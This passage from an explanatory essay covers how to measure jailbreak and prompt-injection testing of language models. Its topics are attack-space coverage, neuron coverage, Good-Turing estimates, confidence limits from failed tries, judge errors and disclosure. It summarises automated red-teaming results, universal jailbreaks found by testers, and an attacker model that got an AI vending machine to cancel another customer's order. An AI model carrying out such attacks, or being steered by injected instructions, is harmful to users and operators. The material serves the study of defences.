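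To find out how coverage relates to the worst remaining weakness, Shihab and Afrin built an artificial grid of 576 cells and gave each a known severity, with 1 as the worst. They let the search explore it and treated every cell it reached as repaired:

| Cells reached and repaired | Worst severity left |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Going from 55% to 82% did nothing for the worst case, because the worst remaining cell was still among those the search had missed. No formula based only on the share of repaired cells can rule this out, as the paper proves. What the share does limit is how many cells are still bad, and therefore the average. At 96%, at most 4% of cells can exceed the small severity of 0.017 that the repair leaves behind. If the worst unrepaired cell has a severity of 0.62 and the repair made no other cell worse, the average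 is at most

0.96 × 0.017 + 0.04 × 0.62 ≈ 0.04

An average of 0.04 sounds safe, but an attacker needs only the cell at 0.62.

Retraining the Qwen model to repair it also reduced the frequency of successful attacks more sharply than their worst-case effect. Attacks worked on 8 of 54 problems before retraining and on 2 to 4 afterwards, depending on the run. The largest score increase fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212.

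A guarantee about the worst case needs a measure of distance between attacks. If testing shows that no tested attack has a severity above ε, then

worst severity ≤ ε + L × r

Here r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and L is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. Nobody knows r for jailbreaks. L is probably large, because Hughes and colleagues found that small changes to a recording could sharply lower its success rate. A safe result for one recording is therefore weak evidence that another recording that sounds almost the same is also safe.

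Shihab and Afrin put rough estimates into this formula for the Qwen model. The limit was 0.48 whether they tested five or 20 of the 25 cells, and it fell to 0.02 only when they tested all 25. They don't present either number as a guarantee, partly because they measured distance between cells, not between texts. They point out that a 5×5 grid doesn't cover the space of possible texts. Two edits in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning, and a new kind of edit may have no cell. The same applies to the ten harms and ten styles in Rainbow Teaming.

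### Internal activations: neuron coverage

A tester with white-box access can use the model's own parts as the denominator for coverage. The simplest such measure is *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Researchers introduced it with DeepXplore in 2017 as a counterpart to code coverage. Other measures divide each neuron's output range into sections and count the sections reached, or track how the outputs of different neurons vary together.

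The comparison between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak in two ways. A line of code either runs or doesn't, but a neuron counts as active only above a chosen threshold. A language model's behaviour also depends on many neurons at once. A hundred neurons that are each on or off have about 10³⁰ combinations, but two tests could be enough to activate every neuron at least once.

Researchers have disputed the value of neuron coverage for years. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics found some coverage measures too weakly connected to model quality, while other researchers reported benefits. Most of that work used image classifiers. Ren and colleagues tested seven measures on language models, from BERT (2018) to LLaMA (2023), mostly with tasks such as classifying news articles.

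The paper's most important experiment altered inputs slightly and compared the alterations that caused errors with those that didn't. If coverage responds to errors, the first group should add much more coverage, but the difference was only 0.32%. New inputs raised coverage mainly because they were new, whether or not they revealed a fault. The coverage measures were better at tracking the variety of a test set, behaving as expected in 26 of 33 cases for the spread of inputs and 30 of 33 for the balance between categories. Using coverage to guide test generation produced 4.56% more errors according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% more according to its introduction.

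An earlier study seems more favourable. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, applied such measures to jailbreaks on four open models, all now old. They ran 1,500 ordinary queries, added 500 more of various kinds, and recorded how much neuron coverage grew. The figures are averages over the four models, for the two kinds of layer in each. Attention layers relate the tokens of a text to one another, and MLP layers process the result:

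| 500 added queries | Growth in attention layers | Growth in MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of ordinary queries | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Plain harmful requests | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Jailbreak attempts | 15.2% | 3.0% |

Jailbreaks clearly activate neurons that ordinary questions don't, at least in the attention layers, but the reason may have little to do with safety. The largest growth, 24%, was in Pythia-12B, which has had no safety training and so has no safeguards to bypass. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and instructions in jailbreaks may explain the growth in such models. The test sets don't include harmless questions in the same templates, which would separate the effect of the odd format from that of the jailbreak. Ren and colleagues' harmless alterations provide such a comparison, though on different tasks, and most of the apparent effect disappeared.

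The thresholds are another obstacle. Zhou and colleagues set them separately for each model, from 0.1 to 50, and the 1,500 ordinary queries then activated between 30% and 53% of the neurons in the attention layers. Different thresholds would have given different percentages, so the percentage itself can't show how much testing remains, and the researchers rely on changes in it instead. They also used activations to recognise jailbreaks, with an average accuracy of 94%. That could be useful for detection, but recognising known jailbreaks doesn't show how many unknown ones a test has missed.

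### Estimating the weaknesses not yet seen

Of the five figures, developers most want the share of existing weaknesses that were found. It is also the only one whose denominator, the total number of weaknesses, can't be counted, though it can sometimes be estimated. Ecologists face the same problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they missed. Böhme applied their methods to fuzzing, treating each test input as an insect and each behaviour of the program, such as a route through its code, as a species. The number of species that turn up only once indicates how much is still missing.

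The basic rule is older. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. By the Good–Turing rule, the chance that the next observation is of a new type is about

f₁ / n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If a search has produced 200 successful jailbreaks and 12 types appear only once, the chance that the next success is of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%.

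The reason is that, if the 200 successes are repeated draws from one distribution, each is equally likely to have come last. Twelve are the only one of their type, so the chance that the last success was of a new type is 12/200. More generally, if type i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types, and the chance of a new type on the next draw is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The two are almost equal when n is large.

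The 6% could belong to one unseen type or to a thousand very rare ones. A related estimate of the number of unseen types, which ecologists also use, is roughly

f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If nine types appear twice, this gives 144/18, or 8. A tester who has found 30 types would then estimate a total of 38 and a coverage of 79%. The estimate tends to be too low when many types are extremely rare, because they leave no trace in the sample.

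With jailbreaks, both estimates depend on how the tester sorts successes into types. The rule gives 100% if every new wording counts as a type, because all 200 successes are then unique, and 0% if they all share the single label "fiction". Errors by the judge also matter, especially among the rare types. If 6 of the 12 types seen once are harmless answers that the judge misread, the estimate falls from 6% to 6/194, or about 3%.

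### Why a guided search breaks the rule

The Good–Turing rule assumes that every draw comes from the same distribution. A guided search violates this assumption by design, since each success changes what it tries next. Fuzzing researchers call the resulting error *adaptive bias*, and it can make the estimate too high or too low.

Suppose a search on the toy model finds a story that works, and 199 of its next 200 successes are variants of that story. The other is the only success of its type, so the rule gives 1/200, or 0.5%. This figure reflects what the search is currently generating, so it can be low even if the toy model has many other weaknesses. If a mutation then produces a crossword clue that works, the search will keep it and mutate it, and several new types may follow quickly.

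Suppose exactly 20 types exist, and a search that avoids repetition finds each once. All 20 are singletons, so the rule gives a probability of 1 that the next success will be of a new type, even though no new types remain.

Böhme first tested the ecologists' estimators on AFL, using more than eight months of computing time on six programs, and found them fairly accurate despite the bias. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blind fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk that remains in a guided campaign. A tester who stopped when the estimate looked low enough might have needed to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer. The estimates are too low because, as in the story example, the chance of finding a particular error grows as the search builds on what it has kept.

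One remedy is to use stretches of the campaign too short for the search to change much. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) shuffle the inputs within each stretch, treat it as a small blind campaign, and extrapolate from the trend across many stretches. Their predictions of how fast a fuzzer would reach new code had at most a tenth of the error of an existing method on four of five programs.

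For jailbreaks, a tester could more easily stop the search from learning and draw a fresh sample from it. The tester would keep the attacker model's weights, the pool of templates and the selection rule fixed while the program collected, say, 200 new successes. The basic version of *Jailbreak-Zero* nearly works this way already, because an untrained attacker model writes every prompt from the same instruction. If Hu and colleagues published the number of topics that contain only one successful prompt, readers could apply the rule themselves. The result would still apply only to the prompts that attacker model tends to write, so an estimate of 0% from a model that writes only in English would not cover prompts in Welsh.

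### Huang and colleagues' claim of wider coverage

Huang and colleagues criticise earlier studies for covering little of the "audio attack space" and claim that their search over wording and sound expands "attack diversity and coverage". They don't define this space or report what share of it they tested. Their results are success rates, the number of rounds before the first success, and how often each kind of mutation appears among successful candidates. None of these shows how many combinations of wording and sound the search tried.

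The claim is reasonable in a narrower sense, because the study includes both cascaded and end-to-end systems and changes both text and sound, while several earlier studies changed only one. Clean speech and three kinds of perturbation, used alone or in pairs, make seven kinds of sound. As a simple measure of coverage, the study could also have reported, for each request, how many of the seven the search had tried with each of its three text mutations.

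Even a perfect score on that measure would not cover most of the ways speech varies. Huang and colleagues generated every recording with the same synthetic American English voice, so the search changed the voice's speed but never the speaker's accent, age or emotion. In Feng and colleagues' test, varying the manner of speaking worked better than varying the waveform.

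## What a search that finds nothing shows

Even a search with wide coverage can end without a single jailbreak. To conclude from this that a system is safe, a developer has to assume four things:

1. The search was strong enough to find a weakness if there was one.
2. The judge would have noticed a success.
3. The tested system was the one the public uses.
4. Real attackers have no larger budget and no better ideas.

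Nasr and colleagues hold that no experiment can prove a defence robust. The most a tester can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail. How strongly such a failure supports the defence's robustness depends on how nearly the four assumptions are met.

### What developers and institutes ran in 2026

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI searched for *universal jailbreaks*, which work on many different requests without being redesigned. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the search combined optimisation, reinforcement learning and other methods, and used over 700,000 GPU-hours. It would take about 80 years on a single A100, the graphics chip that OpenAI uses as its unit.

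OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the rate fell to 0% "for this attack", a result that covers only one jailbreak, which OpenAI had already studied.

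Four private organisations outside OpenAI also red-teamed GPT-5.6 for more than a month, using both people and programs, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the model in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI thinks every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make them slow and costly to find.

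For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier tests and added new rounds of automated red-teaming. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives no budget for these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another test in which attackers hold a conversation with the model and adapt to its answers. The model passes at n attempts only if it withstands all n. Astra did better on this test than earlier models. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6.

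*Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study, tested two Anthropic models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. The strongest attack, a tree search, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of them, or about 900. Anthropic's own tests of prompt injection that June included adaptive attackers, external red-teaming and a live bug bounty.

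### How much zero successes rule out

Suppose a tester sends 300 independent random versions of one request to the toy model and all of them fail. If each had a chance p of succeeding, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, this is about 5%, and at any higher p it is lower still. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. For n failed tries, the limit is

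1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. The last column of the table shows what an attacker with 1,000 tries could achieve if p were exactly at the limit:

| Failed tries in the test | Upper limit on p | Attacker's chance within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

The true p may be far below the limit, or zero. But a tester who wants to be 95% confident that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success must make about 58 times as many tries as the attacker will, and all of them must fail.

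Like a Good–Turing estimate, the limit applies only to the method that produced the tries. The tries must also be independent, so 300 repeats of one prompt count as a single try if the target always picks the most probable word. Close variants of a failed candidate will probably fail too, so 300 candidates from a guided search may give no more information than 30 unrelated ones. If the tester tries 300 different requests once each, the limit applies to the average over such requests, so the target could still be easy to jailbreak on a few of them.

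The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's tests of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations such an agent meets, up to 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable. The scenarios probably weren't a random sample, since people design test scenarios. In a more general prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate against the same model was 2.0% within 15 attempts.

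No reader can work out such a limit for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI gives its budget in GPU-hours and not in tries.

### Was the search strong enough?

A poor search can find nothing even when the system is vulnerable. In *Jailbreak Surface*, attacks that disguised a request by fixed rules almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted. A tester who had tried only the fixed-rule attacks would have reported that both models resisted nearly every attack.

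The best way to rule out a weak attacker is to show that the same search succeeds on other targets. OpenAI's attacker model in *GPT-Red* broke nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. In a replica of an earlier prompt-injection contest, it succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Weakness in the attacker therefore doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of its direct prompt injections.

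But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red wrote. The model may have learned to resist GPT-Red's usual attacks while remaining vulnerable to others. For Astra, OpenAI therefore used *held-out* attackers, which had produced none of the training data. They wrote half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests and were the only attackers in the conversational test. This is much better evidence, though the same company developed both groups of attackers and they may miss the same weaknesses.

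A tester can also plant a weakness. If a developer trains a copy of the toy model to name the colour in crosswords and the search misses it, then finding nothing in the original is only weak evidence that the original has no weaknesses.

### Would the judge have noticed?

If the judge detects only a share h of real successes, the upper limit on p has to be divided by h. The weakest judge in Gao's comparison detected 5.9% of real successes, so after 300 reported failures the limit rises from 1% to 17%. The HarmBench classifier detected 97.4%, so the limit stays close to 1%.

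A search can report zero successes because its judge missed harmful answers. The tester can avoid most of these misses by using a judge that tends to call too many answers harmful. False alarms inflate a success rate but can't produce a zero, so a zero from this judge is more convincing than one from a judge that flags only clear cases. If it flags a few answers, people can read them to check whether they are harmful.

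Many studies recheck only the apparent successes. In *Jailbreak Surface*, for example, a panel of three judge models rechecked every one. To find successes that the first judge missed, somebody also needs to read a sample of the apparent failures. If a person reads 300 randomly chosen failures and finds no missed success, then by the same arithmetic, up to 1% of all the failures could still be successes. In a test with 100,000 failures, that could be 1,000 jailbreaks.

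### Was the tested system the deployed one?

VentureBeat, citing a February 2026 system card, reports that a prompt-injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Because the same model was tested in both settings, the zero success rate applies only to the coding environment.

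OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own test of whether Astra would attack systems outside its assigned task. The test found no such attacks, but it involved two planted services and unusually hard hacking challenges, so OpenAI treats the result as limited evidence about other situations.

A developer can reply that its tests are harder on the model than real use would be. OpenAI, for example, runs its own jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards of the finished product, so an attack that works in those tests may fail against the product. This reply is good when the product only adds protection, but weaker when the product also adds tools, memory or the ability to read a screen, because these give attackers new routes. It is safer to test the product itself. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave outside testers an interface that mirrored the product.

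### Do real attackers have more time or better ideas?

Attackers as a group have more time than any tester. OpenAI's failure rates for Astra are low, but they are averages per attempt. In one prompt-injection test using GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts. If every attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

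UK AISI's testers often needed only hours to find jailbreaks, which suggests that ideas matter as much as computing power. OpenAI doesn't report whether its own search had already found them.

Unlike an outsider, the institute could also see the exact wording of the policy, the reasoning of the model monitoring conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts as they happened. An attacker who gets only a refusal would probably need much longer. So the institute's successes show that the weaknesses exist, but not how quickly an ordinary attacker would find them.

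OpenAI's second reply is that one harmful answer is rarely enough to cause severe harm. It argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, and that if each turn needs a separate jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of turns. That is correct if one refusal ends the attempt. With a 90% chance of success on each of 100 turns, the attacker would complete all of them about 0.003% of the time. But if the attacker can retry a turn, the effort rises only in proportion to the number of turns. With a 1% chance of success per try, 100 turns would take about 10,000 tries. That is still a lot of suspicious traffic, but a universal jailbreak avoids it, which is why OpenAI concentrates on those.

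### What changes after release

A deployed system can react to the search itself. OpenAI reviews accounts that its monitoring flags, and may restrict, suspend or ban them. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of getting the account banned. Without bans, 1,000 tries would succeed 63% of the time. With bans, an account lasts about 90 tries on average, and its chance of success before the ban is

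0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

An attacker with ten such accounts is back at 61%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open more accounts. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes attackers who spread their work over several accounts and sessions. Astra also applies stricter limits to accounts that OpenAI judges high-risk, which lowers p itself as the search goes on.

These measures do nothing against a search that takes place elsewhere. OpenAI demonstrated this with an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the system before attacking the real one, so the real machine's operator would have seen very little of the search. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

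Results also go out of date. An update to GPT-5.6 in August 2026 came with its own report, which again covers jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September, and by the end of the month had added appendices on two more models and on an always-on agent powered by Astra. A clean result for Astra from early September doesn't automatically apply to those models or to the agent. Rerunning old jailbreaks after each change checks only whether known weaknesses have returned.

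OpenAI says it will run automated red-teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 is in use. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI had already described that work as ongoing and not tied to a single launch.

### Microphones, rooms and live conversation

The developers' figures above concern text, code and software agents, so they can't be applied to a voice assistant. Academic tests of speech usually leave out part of the deployed system. Feng and colleagues, for example, sent synthetic speech directly to ten open models.

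Playing audio aloud in a room could make an attack either less or more likely to succeed than uploading the file, so a search that finds nothing with uploaded files may not predict the result there. Echoes can spoil a precisely shaped waveform, as happened to an early gradient attack. But each playing also reaches the microphone slightly differently, which gives the attacker a new variation without editing the file. A file that failed as an upload might succeed on its fiftieth playing. The tester should therefore count each playing as a try and report the distance, the loudspeaker and the background noise.

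Live conversation adds interruptions, hesitation and earlier turns. Feng and colleagues cite 2026 research in which long, manipulative exchanges gradually weakened a model's safeguards. A test that plays one recording and scores one answer would miss this. Feng and colleagues also argue that testers should judge an audio attack not only by its success rate but also by the computation it needs, its delay, its number of queries and how easily it can be detected. Delay may matter most in a live call, because the attacker has to either prepare each new recording while the assistant waits or have it ready in advance.

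### Publishing attacks

Nasr and colleagues accept that others could misuse their attack methods, but they think not publishing them would be more dangerous. They argue that without capable public tools, people will deploy defences that only appear to work. Their paper describes the methods and prints several successful attacks, some of them shortened. They also explained the purpose of their contest to the companies whose models they used in it. They ask designers of new defences to release them in a form that others can easily attack. HackAgent, the program behind *Jailbreak Surface*, is open source.

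The case against publishing a jailbreak is that anyone can copy it without skill, even if finding it took a great deal. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use so that attackers don't get the abilities it trained into the model, but it has published GPT-Red's results and a sample attack that GPT-5.6 resists. It also says the safeguards section of Astra's system card summarizes an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI shares some of its biological threat scenarios only with selected outside experts.

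A common compromise in software security is to tell the developer first and publish once the flaw is fixed. OpenAI followed the first half of this rule with the vending machine. The rule suits jailbreaks less well, because a published jailbreak that no longer works can still be a good seed for someone else's search, as GPTFuzzer's results showed. But secrecy gains little time if skilled testers can find new jailbreaks within hours.

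To judge a failed search, a reader needs to know the number of independent tries, the judge's recall, the exact system tested and the kinds of attack the search could produce. The reader doesn't need working prompts or trained attacker models, which are the subject of much of the disagreement. OpenAI could publish the number of candidates it tried against GPT-5.6 without helping attackers much.
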